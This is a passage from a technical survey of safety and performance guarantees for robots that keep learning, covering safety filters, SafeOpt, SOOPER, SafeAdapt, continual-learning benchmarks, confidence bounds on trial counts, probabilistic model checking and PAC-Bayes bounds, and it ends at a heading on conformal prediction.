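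No guarantee holds once the filter is removed. The theorem in *CBF-RL* applies to a controller that satisfies the barrier condition in every state, allowing for a small error from discrete time steps. A filter can satisfy this condition by construction, but a neural network trained to imitate the filter satisfies it only where training succeeded, and nobody has checked every state. In the navigation test, the combined policy failed in 1.0% of the environments with the filter and 7.3% without it.

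A separate filter matters more when the robot keeps learning, because an update to the policy can change learned behavior but cannot weaken the filter. If the G1 later learns to carry boxes, catastrophic forgetting might affect how it avoids obstacles. An engineer would also have to measure the 92.7% success rate again after every update. Training with both a filter and a penalty is still useful because it produces a policy that seldom needs correction, but if the robot will continue to learn, it is sensible to keep the filter running as well.

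### Filters can hide unsafe policies

A filter that works well makes it harder to notice that the policy has become unsafe. In the navigation test, the filter-only policy had a success rate of 98.8% with its filter, but without the filter it failed more often than it succeeded. If a robot keeps learning, its policy could gradually become unsafe in this way while its work record remained good.

If the filter is valid, the safety bound holds despite the policy's hidden deterioration. The deterioration becomes dangerous when the filter's assumptions fail. For example, if a camera fails to detect a glass door, the filter will not intervene, and a policy that has learned to drive at obstacles until something stops it will hit the door at full speed. A more cautious policy might have been moving slowly. Because the policy's behaviour has come to depend on the filter, the two are not independent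 layers of protection.

Engineers can detect some of this by recording how often the filter intervenes and how much it changes each command. Muraccioli and colleagues measured the size of the changes on the H1, where the torque version altered the policy's command by 2.6 newton-metres on average and by up to 39.4. If the average rose after an update, that would suggest the policy had got worse, even if the robot still did its job. Before installing a new version, engineers can also run it in simulation without the filter, as Yang and colleagues did.

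A low intervention rate is weak evidence that the policy is safe, because the robot may not have met the situations where it would behave badly. If the learner is penalized for each intervention, it may also reduce the count by avoiding part of its task, such as a narrow aisle where the filter often slows it down. To know that a policy would be safe without its filter, an engineer has to prove something about its parameters, for example that they lie in a region where every policy meets the bound.

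## Restricting the updates a learner may make

A run-time filter corrects the actions of a policy that may be unsafe. An engineer can also restrict the learner so that every new version of the policy meets the bound before the robot uses it. The main problem is judging a policy that has never run, because normally nobody knows which policies are acceptable until the robot has tried them.

### SafeOpt: testing only settings that are probably good enough

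SafeOpt is an algorithm that tunes a controller by experiment while avoiding bad settings. The engineer supplies one setting that already works, a way to score each trial, and a threshold below which no trial should fall. A Gaussian process fitted to the scores so far returns an estimate μ and a standard deviation σ for every untested setting. SafeOpt then calculates two limits for the score,

l = μ − βσ and u = μ + βσ

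and allows a setting only if its lower limit l is at or above the threshold. A larger β makes the algorithm more cautious.

SafeOpt chooses each trial from the allowed settings that might be the best and those that might enlarge the allowed set. To find the second group, it checks whether any forbidden setting would qualify if a trial of an allowed setting returned that setting's upper limit u. It then tests the setting from both groups with the widest gap between its limits.

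For example, suppose an arm has a gain that an engineer can set to 4 or any higher whole number, and every trial must score at least 60 points. Before the first trial, the Gaussian process estimates 60 points for every gain, with a standard deviation of 15. It assumes a correlation of 0.9 between the scores of neighbouring gains, which falls by the same factor with each further step. If measurements are exact and the highest gain tested so far scored y, a gain n steps above it has

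μ = 60 + 0.9ⁿ(y − 60)

σ = 15√(1 − 0.9²ⁿ)

The arm starts with a gain of 4 and scores 75. With β = 2, only a gain of 5 qualifies for the next trial. The arm tries it and scores 80.

| Gain | Limits after the trial of gain 4 | Allowed? | Limits after the trial of gain 5 | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60.4 to 86.6 | Yes | Measured: 80 | Yes |
| 6 | 54.6 to 89.7 | No | 64.9 to 91.1 | Yes |
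| 7 | 50.4 to 91.5 | No | 58.6 to 93.8 | No |

After the first trial, the best estimate for a gain of 6 was 72, well above the threshold, but SafeOpt ruled it out because the score might have been as low as 54.6. The good result at a gain of 5 made 6 acceptable. If 5 had scored less than about 74.5, 6 would have stayed forbidden and the search would have ended, even if a gain of 8 would have scored very well. SafeOpt looks for the best setting it can reach through allowed ones, which may not be the best setting overall.

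Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, used a modified version of SafeOpt to tune two gains on a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. The gains controlled the drone's motion in one horizontal direction, while separate controllers handled the rest. In each trial the drone had to move one metre, and its score depended on its errors and control effort over five seconds. The researchers gave the algorithm 10,000 pairs of gains to choose from, deliberately including some that were certain to cause a crash.

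The first pair of gains was stable but performed poorly. After 30 trials, SafeOpt had found gains that moved the drone quickly and smoothly, and it had never tried a pair that scored below the threshold. An ordinary optimizer of the same type would have started with the pair for which its predictions were most uncertain, and that pair makes the drone unstable.

The threshold in these flights is a performance bound on every trial. It limits danger only indirectly, because an unstable drone usually gets a low score if the trial lasts long enough. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends SafeOpt to handle separate safety constraints, so an engineer can also limit quantities that the score does not capture.

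### What SafeOpt has to assume

In the example, the limits depend on the assumed correlation of 0.9. If the true correlation were 0.6, the lower limit for a gain of 5 would be 45, and the arm should never have tried that gain. A Gaussian process can't reliably detect such a mistake from one or two trials.

The safety theorem in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* requires an upper limit on the score function's norm, a number that is larger for functions that vary more abruptly. The engineer can calculate a suitable β from this limit, but in practice nobody knows the norm. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) points out that earlier implementations replaced the calculated β with a constant, usually 2, and so lost the theoretical guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues also used 2, so the theorem doesn't cover their 30 flights, although the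 flights are good evidence that the method can work.

According to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), a limit set below the true norm can easily lead to unsafe trials, while one set far above it can make the uncertainty so wide that no new setting ever qualifies as safe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) instead over-estimates the norm from the data and proves a safety guarantee for the resulting algorithm. The estimate tightens as more samples are collected.

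SafeOpt also works only for a few parameters. A grid with 100 values per gain has 10,000 points for two gains and a trillion for six. A neural network has thousands of weights or more, so a learner that trains one needs another way to decide what it may try.

### SOOPER: exploring with a cautious policy in reserve

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) describes SOOPER, which trains a neural-network policy and relies on an older, more cautious one for safety. The cautious policy can come from a simulator or from recorded data. It may be slow, but it must be safe under every version of the dynamics the engineer considers plausible.

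SOOPER measures harm as a cost, for instance one point for each moment in contact with an obstacle, and the engineer sets a budget d for each run. Before each action, the program adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of what would follow if the robot took the action and the cautious policy then finished the run. The learned policy may act only if

cost so far + γᵗ·Q(s, a) < d

Here Q is the pessimistic estimate, t is the number of steps taken and γ is the discount factor. Otherwise the cautious policy acts. For example, suppose the budget is 5, the robot has used 2, and discounting is negligible. If the estimate for a tight turn is 2.5, the total is 4.5 and the robot may turn. If the estimate is 3.5, the total is 5.5 and the cautious policy acts instead.

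This resembles the Simplex switch, but SOOPER also uses the switch to train the policy. Most training happens in a learned model of the robot's dynamics, where mistakes do no damage. A simulated run ends when the cautious policy would have taken over, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would have collected from that point. The learner therefore learns to avoid takeovers where it can safely do better by itself.

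The learner also receives a bonus for visiting states where the dynamics model is uncertain. Real runs through those states improve the model, so the cost estimates become less pessimistic and the learned policy gets more freedom. SOOPER can therefore enlarge its set of safe policies while it learns the task, without a separate exploration phase.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every run during learning. Because this limits only the expected cost, individual runs can still exceed the budget. If a collision adds 10 points to the cost and the budget is 1, a policy that collides in one run out of ten can satisfy the constraint. Wendl and colleagues list guarantees about particular states among the open problems.

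The proof makes an assumption about the complexity of the dynamics similar to SafeOpt's, and assumes a known limit on how sharply the dynamics, rewards and costs vary between states. The practical version trains several neural networks to predict the robot's motion and uses their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. This is reasonable, but the networks may all make the same wrong prediction. The guarantee holds only if the real dynamics lie within the calculated range of uncertainty.

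In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them. It received commands 60 times a second, with delays in its motors and in the cameras that tracked it. Its cautious policy came from a simulator. Wendl and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, and the final policy collected roughly twice the reward of the cautious one. The measured costs, averaged over the five runs, stayed within the limit throughout.

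This is more demanding than tuning two gains, and the car explored on the real track. But it had only one task, and its training consisted of separate runs, each from a new starting position, whereas a robot in a warehouse may have to continue from wherever its last mistake left it. Wendl and colleagues mention learning without resets as another open problem.

### Many tasks and one set of constraints

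When several tasks share knowledge, an update for one task may change the robot's behaviour in the others. In *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret*, Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton (2015) restrict these updates with constraints for every task the learner has encountered.

They write the policy parameters for task t as

αₜ = L·sₜ

The matrix L holds knowledge that all the tasks share, and sₜ is a list of numbers that says how to combine it for task t. Changing L for a new task also changes every old policy. Each task has its own constraints,

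Aₜ·αₜ ≤ bₜ

in which the engineer chooses Aₜ and bₜ. For example, suppose a joint's motor torque is its gain times its position error. If the error is at most 0.5 radians and the torque must not exceed 10 newton-metres, the gain must not exceed 20.

In each round, the learner practises one task and calculates an update, ignoring the constraints. It then projects the result, replacing it with the closest parameters that satisfy the constraints of all the tasks so far. If the update in the example would set the gain to 26, the projection reduces it to 20.

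The method also has a performance bound, which limits the learner's *regret*. Regret is the difference between the learner's total loss and the total loss of the best fixed choice in hindsight:

regret = Σ lⱼ(θⱼ) − min over u of Σ lⱼ(u)

Here θⱼ denotes the learner's parameters in round j, lⱼ is the loss in that round, and u is any fixed set of parameters that satisfies the constraints. If a learner loses 5, 3 and 2 points in three rounds, and the best fixed choice would have lost 2 points in each, its regret is 10 − 6 = 4.

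Bou Ammar and colleagues prove that the regret after R rounds grows no faster than √R. If it is at most 10√R, for example, the average regret per round is at most 1 after 100 rounds and 0.1 after 10,000. The learner's average performance therefore approaches that of the best fixed choice. They report that earlier lifelong learners had regret that grew in proportion to R, so their average regret was not guaranteed to shrink. SOOPER has a similar bound on its regret, measured against the best policy that stays within the budget.

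A regret bound limits the total regret over all rounds, so it can still permit a very large loss in one round. In the example, a total regret of 1,000 over 10,000 rounds could come from many small losses or from a single catastrophic one. The bound also compares the learner only with other policies of the same form. If none of them can do the task, low regret doesn't show that the learner can.

The 2015 bound has another weakness for a robot with a long working life. Its constant grows at least in proportion to the number of different tasks. If the same ten tasks keep recurring, the average regret still falls towards zero. But if every round brings a new task, the bound on the average regret grows with time and is no longer useful.

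The experiments used simulations of a mass on a spring, a pole balanced on a cart, and a quadrotor, with ten versions of each. The quadrotor needed as many as 10,000 rounds of 50 trajectories. The researchers specified the safe regions of the parameters in advance. For a controller with a few gains, an engineer can often work out such a region from the physics. In a neural network, one weight may affect thousands of situations, so the region has to be calculated.

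### SafeAdapt: a box of safe parameters

Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SAFEADAPT*, present a method for doing this. It begins with a policy that is already safe on an old task and lets it learn a new one in three steps:

1. The engineer supplies a rule that labels an action as unsafe if it could lead to a forbidden state at the next step. The program applies the rule to every state of the old task and keeps a list of the states where at least one action is unsafe.
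2. The program calculates how far each network parameter can move while the policy still chooses a safe action in every listed state. The result is a range for each parameter. Together the ranges form a box around the original policy.
3. The policy learns the new task with any gradient-based method. After each update, the program clips every parameter that has left its range back to the nearest end of the range.

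For example, suppose a network has two weights, w₁ and w₂. In one state, stopping is safe and has a score of 2w₁, while continuing is unsafe and has a score of 2w₂. The policy takes the action with the higher score. After training on the old task, w₁ is 0.8 and w₂ is 0.5. If the box lets each weight move by up to 0.1, the score for stopping is at least 1.4 and the score for continuing is at most 1.2, so every policy in the box stops. If an update for the new task lowers w₁ to 0.65, the program raises it to 0.7, the lowest value the box allows. A box that let each weight move by 0.15 would be too large, because both scores could then be 1.3.

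For a larger network, the program uses *interval bound propagation*, which carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. The calculated ranges contain every value that can occur, but usually also some that cannot, and this excess grows with the number of layers. The box may therefore exclude many safe policies.

When a state has several safe actions, say m of them, the program requires their combined probability to exceed m/(m + 1) everywhere in the box. With two safe actions, the combined probability must exceed 2/3, so at least one of them has a probability above 1/3. The unsafe actions share less than 1/3, so the most probable action must be safe. The program searches for the largest box by volume that meets this requirement.

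The guarantee then holds for every version of the policy, because clipping keeps every update inside the box. The engineer does not need to know the new task, the length of training or the mistakes the learner will make. Unlike a run-time filter, the box keeps the policy itself from losing its safe behaviour.

### Frozen Lake

A common way to reduce catastrophic forgetting is *elastic weight consolidation*, which penalizes changes to the weights that mattered most for an earlier task. The learner minimizes

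loss on the new task + Σ (λ/2)·Fᵢ·(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Fᵢ measures the weight's importance by how strongly a small change in it would have affected the old policy's action probabilities.

Under the penalty, a weight can move any distance if the loss on the new task falls steeply enough. Suppose λFᵢ is 10, and the loss on the new task falls by 1 for each unit the weight moves. The learner then moves the weight by 0.1. If the loss falls by 5 per unit, the learner moves the weight by 0.5. Clipping would stop the weight at the same point in both cases.

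Anisimov and colleagues compared the two methods on Frozen Lake, a simulated 4 × 4 grid where a policy must reach a goal without falling through holes in the ice. The policy first learned one arrangement of holes and then another. The table shows averages over ten random seeds.

| Method used for the new task | Critical states with a safe choice, old task | Safe trajectories, old task | Goal reached, old task | Goal reached, new task |
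|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Free retraining | 88% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 30% | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 90% | 100% |

All three retrained policies solved the new task every time, so SafeAdapt's restriction did not measurably reduce performance on it. After free retraining, the first two columns differ widely. The policy still made a safe choice in 88% of the critical states, but only 10% of its trajectories were safe, because one bad choice on the usual route makes the whole trajectory unsafe. An engineer who samples states at random could easily underestimate this danger.

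In the second test, Poisoned Apple, the policy had to collect good apples on a 5 × 5 grid and avoid poisoned ones. Free retraining and elastic weight consolidation each left the policy with a safe choice in 93% of the critical states on average. Its trajectories on the old task were still all safe, because they happened to avoid the remaining critical states. SafeAdapt again preserved a safe choice in every critical state and matched free retraining on the new task.

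Frozen Lake is very different from a robot's environment. SafeAdapt needs a finite number of states because the program has to check every critical one, and a robot's joint angles and speeds vary continuously. In Frozen Lake, the policy also received a signal identifying its current task, which makes it easier to keep the old and new tasks separate. Anisimov and colleagues tested grids of up to 8 × 8, where the policy stayed perfectly safe on the old task but its performance on the new one dropped slightly.

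The certificate covers only the old task, so the policy may fall into any of the holes in the new arrangement while learning it. The certificate also applies only when the policy takes its most probable action, but PPO, the learning method used in the experiments, explores by choosing actions at random according to their probabilities. A policy could pass the test and still have a 30% chance of choosing an unsafe action at a given step. A robot that learns while it works would therefore need additional protection.

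The labels account for only the next step, which is enough on a grid where the only way to fall is to move into a hole. For the braking robot, the engineer would instead have to label actions as unsafe if they take the robot out of its safe set, because a collision can become unavoidable well before it happens. Anisimov and colleagues suggest deriving the labels from a shield, which would take later steps into account.

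The engineer would presumably want to certify the second task as well. The policy would then have to stay inside both boxes, and after ten tasks inside all ten. Each new box can only reduce the space left for learning, and nothing guarantees that this space contains a policy that can do the next task. The experiments covered only two tasks, so they don't show how quickly the space would run out.

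### Whether a robot that keeps a skill also keeps it safe

In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether methods that prevent forgetting also preserve safe behaviour. They compared eight learning algorithms on simulated robots whose bodies or tasks changed. One was a two-legged runner that lost a leg or got it back every million time steps. It was rewarded for running fast, but exceeding about 3.2 m/s counted as a safety violation. Another was an arm that had to turn off a tap, press a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug.

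The table compares results for four of the algorithms, averaged over five random seeds. PPO is an ordinary reinforcement-learning method with no protection against forgetting or harm. CPO (constrained policy optimization) limits the expected cost of each update but does nothing to prevent forgetting. Safe EWC uses elastic weight consolidation and subtracts five times the cost from the reward. Forgetting is the drop in reward when a task returns, as a share of what the robot had gained by learning it.

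| Algorithm | Runner: reward | Runner: forgetting | Runner: cost | Arm: success | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 112,210 |
| PPO with elastic weight consolidation | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 68,818 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 25,014 |

Protection against forgetting did little for safety by itself. On a third robot, which had four legs and a speed limit, elastic weight consolidation reduced PPO's already low forgetting from 0.022 to 0.008, while the cost rose from 9,181 to 11,062. With only five seeds, the rise could be chance, but the cost clearly did not fall along with the forgetting. This is to be expected, because the method's penalty protects whatever the old policy did, including running too fast if that was how the robot earned its reward.

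Coursey and colleagues gave less protection to weights associated with unsafe behaviour so that the network could forget it. This doesn't teach the network a safe alternative, and the safety cost hardly changed, at 6,294 for the runner and 11,209 for the four-legged robot.

Safe EWC achieved the lowest costs on both running robots and kept much of the reward, but its success rate on the arm's tasks was only 14%, against 85% for CPO. The arm's costs varied so much between runs and tasks that the standard deviation was larger than the average for the other three algorithms in the table, so the difference in success is more reliable than the exact ranking by cost.

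CPO had a different problem, which matters more for a robot in service. Its cost rose sharply when the arm first switched from the tap to the button, even though the rule about the mug had not changed, and rose again when the button task returned. A robot may therefore be most dangerous just after it changes tasks, which an average over the whole training period would not show.

In these experiments, the algorithms had information about when a task had changed. The constraints were soft, meaning they discouraged violations without forbidding them, so the experiments do not test hard limits such as SafeAdapt's. SafeAdapt's results show that a policy can also stay safe while losing skill at the old task. On Poisoned Apple, the policy still made a safe choice in every critical state, but its reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after unrestricted retraining. An engineer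 who wants to preserve both safety and skill has to specify and check each separately.

Some evidence from real robots suggests that a learner can do reasonably well on both. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of robots that improve themselves, describes a method called Safe Continual Domain Adaptation (Josifovski and colleagues, 2025). The method trains a policy with safety costs across varied simulated conditions, then penalizes changes to the important parameters while the robot adapts. It leaves its estimates of reward and cost free to adjust to the new conditions. In the robot tests, the method reduced forgetting and kept average costs under control, though a limit on average costs is a weaker guarantee than SafeAdapt's.

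## Guarantees about how well the task is done

No filter can block a failure to deliver a parcel, so a performance bound needs evidence about the policy itself and the jobs it will be used for. The braking robot's highest safe speed follows from its distance to the wall and the strength of its brakes, whichever policy is in use. Its delivery rate depends on the policy and on doors, lifts, lighting and customers, which nobody has equations for. Engineers therefore estimate the rate from samples, and the resulting bounds are almost always probabilistic.

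### What a run of successes shows

Suppose a courier robot completes 100 trial deliveries out of 100. Its true success rate may still be below 100%, because a robot that fails occasionally can have a lucky run. If the success rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of n successes in a row is pⁿ. The 95% lower confidence limit is the value of p at which this probability is only 5%:

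pⁿ = 0.05

For n = 100, p is about 0.97. A robot with a success rate below 97% would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 100 trials. The robot's success rate may be much higher than 97%, but 100 trials are too few to show it.

| Success rate to show | Failure-free trials for one policy | Failure-free trials for each of 50 policies, with 95% confidence in all 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 66 |
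| 95% | 59 | 135 |
| 99% | 299 | 688 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 6,905 |

To show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the robot needs 2,995 trials without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials. The phone-packaging policy in *Learning from Fleet Experience* succeeded in 118 of 120 trials, and the same method gives a lower limit of about 95% for its success rate.

These numbers hold only if the trials are independent and take place under the conditions in which the robot will work. If a kitchen robot succeeds ten times in each of ten kitchens, it has 100 successes, but the trials in one kitchen share cupboards and lighting. In the worst case, the first trial in a kitchen determines the outcome of the other nine. The engineer then has only ten independent trials, and the lower limit falls from 97% to 74%.

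### Fifty updates

A trial is evidence about the policy that was tested, so updating the policy makes the evidence out of date. If an engineer makes a separate claim with 95% confidence about each of 50 updates, and each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 50 are right is about 8%.

To be 95% confident that all 50 updates have failure rates below 1 in 1,000, the engineer can divide the permitted 5% chance of error evenly, which leaves 0.1% for each update. Each update then needs 6,905 trials without a failure. That is about 345,000 trials in total, or 240 days of continuous testing at one minute per trial.

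An even split also requires the engineer to know the number of updates in advance. For a robot that may go on learning indefinitely, the engineer can instead give update number k a share of 5%/(k(k + 1)). These shares never add up to more than 5%, but they shrink with each update, so later updates need more evidence. The first update needs about 3,700 trials and the fiftieth about 10,800.

Reusing old trials would save most of this work, but it requires some known connection between the new policy and the old one, such as a limit on how much they differ. Suppose that in every situation the new policy chooses a different action from the old one with a probability of at most ε. Over a task of H steps, the probability that their choices ever differ is at most Hε, so the success rate cannot fall by more than Hε. With 200 steps and an ε of 0.01%, the loss is at most two percentage points. With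 an ε of 1%, Hε exceeds 100%, so the formula no longer limits the loss.

An engineer can also run the new policy on the sensor readings recorded in old trials. If the policy chooses exactly the recorded action at every step of a trial, the result would have been the same, so the trial still counts. The engineer must repeat the other trials under the same conditions or count them as failures. This works only with recordings that the learner did not train on, because the policy may agree with its training data more often than with new data.

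If the old policy chose its actions at random, statisticians can instead weight each old trial by how much more or less likely the new policy would have been to produce it. The weights soon become extreme. If the new policy is only 5% more likely to take each of the 100 actions in a trial, that trial counts 131 times, and the estimate depends on a few trials that happen to have large weights.

### Testing whether an update is an improvement

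Before releasing an update, engineers may only want to know whether it is better than the version it replaces. Even then, they need about 435 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in success rate from 90% to 95%, at the usual 5% significance level.

Testing until the difference looks convincing and then stopping raises the risk of a false conclusion, because each extra look at the data is another chance to see a convincing difference by luck. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, developed a sequential test that accounts for this. Evaluators can check the results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough, while the test keeps the risk of a false conclusion below a level chosen beforehand.

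Evaluators' expectations can also distort the comparison, for example if they place objects more carefully for the policy they prefer. The Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025) describes blind, randomized trials of policies trained on many tasks at once. In a blind trial, the person running the robot does not know which policy is in control.

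If an engineer installs only proven improvements, no accepted update lowers the success rate, which is a statistical version of the argument from Lyapunov's method. The argument fails if a test wrongly accepts a worse policy, so the engineer again has to divide the permitted error across 50 updates. It also covers only the tested tasks, so an update that improves phone packing may still make charger packing worse.

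### Evidence from a simulator

A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight, but its success rate applies to the real robot only if the engineer also knows how far the two can differ. Akella, Rosolia and Ames (2021), in *Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems*, make this into a calculation. They give each run a robustness score, which is positive if the run meets the specification and larger the more comfortably it does so. If a difference of one unit between two motions can change the score by at most L, then

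average real score ≥ lowest average simulated score − L × largest average gap

The gap is the difference between real and simulated motion under the same conditions. For example, with L = 1, if a robot keeps an average clearance of at least 0.5 metres in simulation and its real path differs from the simulated one by 0.2 metres on average, its real average clearance is at least 0.3 metres. A Gaussian process guides the search for the lowest score and the largest gap, so the result holds with a stated probability.

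Because a good average can conceal frequent failures, Akella and colleagues bound a stricter quantity, the average minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

The test used a noisier copy of a Segway simulator in place of a real Segway. The bound held, but measuring the gap between the simulator and a physical robot is the harder part of the problem, and an update can change that gap because it changes how the robot moves.

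### Model checking for service robots

Some tasks consist of steps that a robot repeats many times a day, such as driving along a corridor or passing through a door. An engineer can measure the success rate of each step and use these rates to calculate the success rate of a whole task, even one the robot has never performed. *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq et al., 2019) does this with *probabilistic model checking*, which calculates the probability that a system meets a formal specification.

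Their model starts from a map of places joined by edges. As the robot works, it records whether it travelled each edge successfully and how long it took. These records supply the probabilities for a *Markov decision process*, which lists the possible results of each action in each state and how likely each is. In one of their examples, a robot driving between two points has a 0.7 probability of arriving, a 0.2 probability of ending up somewhere else, and a 0.1 probability of getting stuck. At lunchtime, when the area is crowded, the probability of getting stuck rises to 0.4.

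The engineer writes the task in temporal logic, the language also used for shields. The program then finds the highest achievable probability of success V(s) from each state s:

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s' | s, a)·V(s')

Here P(s' | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s'. V is 1 once the robot has finished the task and 0 if it can no longer finish. If several policies have the same probability of success, the program chooses the one that completes the most of the task when the whole task is impossible. If there is still a tie, it chooses the fastest.

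In a simulated office, for example, the robot had to visit three rooms without ever blocking a fire exit. Each door was open with a probability of 0.9. A short cut led past the exit, but taking it carried a 0.2 probability of ending up in front of the exit. The calculated policy took a longer route and was guaranteed to succeed with a probability of 0.9³, or 0.729, in an expected 17.27 seconds. Starting with the short cut would have reduced the probability of success to at most 0.583.

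The guarantee is exact for the model. It holds in the real office if the recorded rates still apply and the result of each step depends only on the state in the model. Doors and crowds follow daily routines, so Pulido Fentanes, Lacerda and colleagues (2015), in *Now or later*, model each action's success rate as a sum of periodic patterns. The planner takes the predicted rates for one moment, which Lacerda and colleagues call a "snapshot", and keeps them fixed while it calculates. If the task begins at 11:50 and lasts into the lunch break, some of the rates will be wrong.

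### What the service robots achieved

The European research project STRANDS put such robots to work in offices and in a care home in Vienna. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) reports that in the first four deployments the robots operated for 104 days, drove 116 kilometres and completed 8,444 tasks. The longest run without an unrecoverable failure or an unplanned visit from an expert lasted 28 days. According to the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Mission Planning for Mobile Robots with Probabilistic Guarantees*, the group's later deployments brought the total operating time to more than a year.

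Much of this endurance came from recovering after failures. When a robot got stuck, it tried remedies such as waiting, reversing along its path or asking a passer-by for help. In the 2015 deployments, about 39% of 2,288 recovery attempts succeeded, with success defined as no new failure within a minute or a metre. Only 16 of 263 attempts to free a robot stuck on a carpet succeeded. The planner used the record of failures to avoid edges where they had occurred.

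The calculation was also fast enough for daily use. At an innovation centre in Milton Keynes, a robot delivered objects across more than 2,000 square metres, with 94 places on its map and four doors that people had to hold open. Its model had 10,976 states, and all the planning took less than seven seconds.

These results show that robots can collect the necessary statistics and plan with them, but not that the promised probabilities were right. To check the probabilities, an engineer would group the tasks by promised probability and count the successes in each group. If the probabilities were right, about 90% of the tasks with a promise of 90% should succeed. Lacerda and colleagues report no such comparison. Hawes and colleagues note that their two main measures, the length of a run and the share of the permitted time spent on tasks, do not measure the quality of the service.

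A more technical weakness is that the calculation treats each estimated success rate as the true rate. Suppose a route has 20 edges and the robot has succeeded on 99 of 100 attempts at each. Using 99% for every edge gives a guaranteed success rate of 82% for the route. But the 95% lower limit for 99 successes in 100 is about 95.3%, and if the true rate for every edge were that low, the robot would complete the route only 39% of the time.

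*Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2024) replaces each single estimate with a range and calculates a range for the mission's success. In the simulation, an underwater robot inspects and cleans the chains that hold floating wind turbines in place. It may attempt to clean a chain only under a plan that keeps the probability of catastrophic damage at or below 5% and fits the remaining energy. At the third chain, all eight plans were acceptable at first. After one failed attempt, seven remained, and the robot switched to a plan that cleaned fewer chains. After a second failure, five remained, and it switched to another plan that cleaned the same number. It cleaned the chain on its third attempt.

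The rate of catastrophic damage is harder to estimate than the rate of failed cleaning because the robot should never have experienced such damage. Zhao and colleagues combine the time the robot has worked without damage with experts' prior judgements about how likely various damage rates are. Their method needs only a few such judgements instead of a complete probability distribution, but the resulting range of estimates is only as reliable as the judgements.

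Dividing the task into steps, unlike running whole-task trials, lets the engineer keep some of the old records as the robot learns. If an update changes only how the robot passes through doors, the engineer can discard the records for doors and keep those for corridors, provided the new door skill leaves the robot in much the same position as the old one did. If the robot now emerges at an angle, the old corridor records may no longer apply.

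### PAC-Bayes bounds for new environments

A robot may have to work in buildings it has never seen, where it has no records of the corridors. *PAC-Bayes* bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") relate its performance in new environments to its performance in a sample of training environments. Anirudha Majumdar's group at Princeton University applied these bounds to robot control.

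The engineer first chooses a probability distribution P₀ over policies without looking at the training environments. Training then produces a new distribution P, and the robot draws its policy from P. Let the cost of a run be 0 for success and 1 for failure. With a probability of at least 1 − δ over the choice of N training environments, every distribution P satisfies

failure rate in new environments ≤ failure rate in training + √[(KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N]

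KL(P‖P₀), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved the distribution from its starting point. The penalty is larger for a policy that closely fits the training environments, because it may have learned their peculiarities. The table shows the penalty in percentage points for δ = 1%.

| Training environments | Penalty for a divergence of 5 | Penalty for a divergence of 100 |
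|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3 | 23.3 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

For instance, if a policy fails in 4% of 1,000 training environments and the divergence is 5, it will fail in at most 12.3% of new ones. The group trains its policies to make this upper bound small, so the learner gives up some training performance when doing so improves the guarantee.

Princeton University's *Machine learning guarantees robots' performance in unknown territory* describes a test on a small drone that had trained on a thousand simulated obstacle courses. The guaranteed success rate was 88.4%. The drone then flew down a real 60-foot corridor among randomly placed cardboard cylinders and avoided them all in 18 of 20 trials (90%).

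The observed success rate is consistent with the guarantee, but 20 trials are a weak test of it. The 95% lower confidence limit on the success rate is only about 72%, and a drone with a true success rate of 75% would do at least this well in about 9% of such tests. The theorem also assumes that the new environments come from the same distribution as the training ones. Here the training courses were simulated and the test course was real, so the guarantee depended on the simulator being realistic.

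The bound limits an average over environments, so a drone that always crashes in one kind of corridor can satisfy it if such corridors are rare. Majumdar puts the group's guarantees at about 80% to 95%, depending on the task, and says that 95% is probably not enough for a drone in a real environment. Part of the difficulty, as the table shows, is that even a policy with no failures in training would need a great many environments to bring the penalty below 1%.

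An unusual strength of PAC-Bayes for lifelong learning is that its inequality holds for every distribution P at once. It therefore covers any number of updates trained on the same environments, and the engineer does not have to divide the allowed probability of error among them. But the engineer has to run each update in all N environments again to measure its training failure rate, which is easy in a simulator but usually impossible in a thousand real buildings.

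The 2013 paper *A PAC-Bayesian bound for Lifelong Learning* applies similar reasoning to whole tasks, so the number of tasks becomes the sample size. A robot may learn only ten tasks in its first year. With ten samples and δ = 5%, the formula above would give a penalty of at least 49 percentage points, even if training had not moved the distribution.

### Conformal prediction

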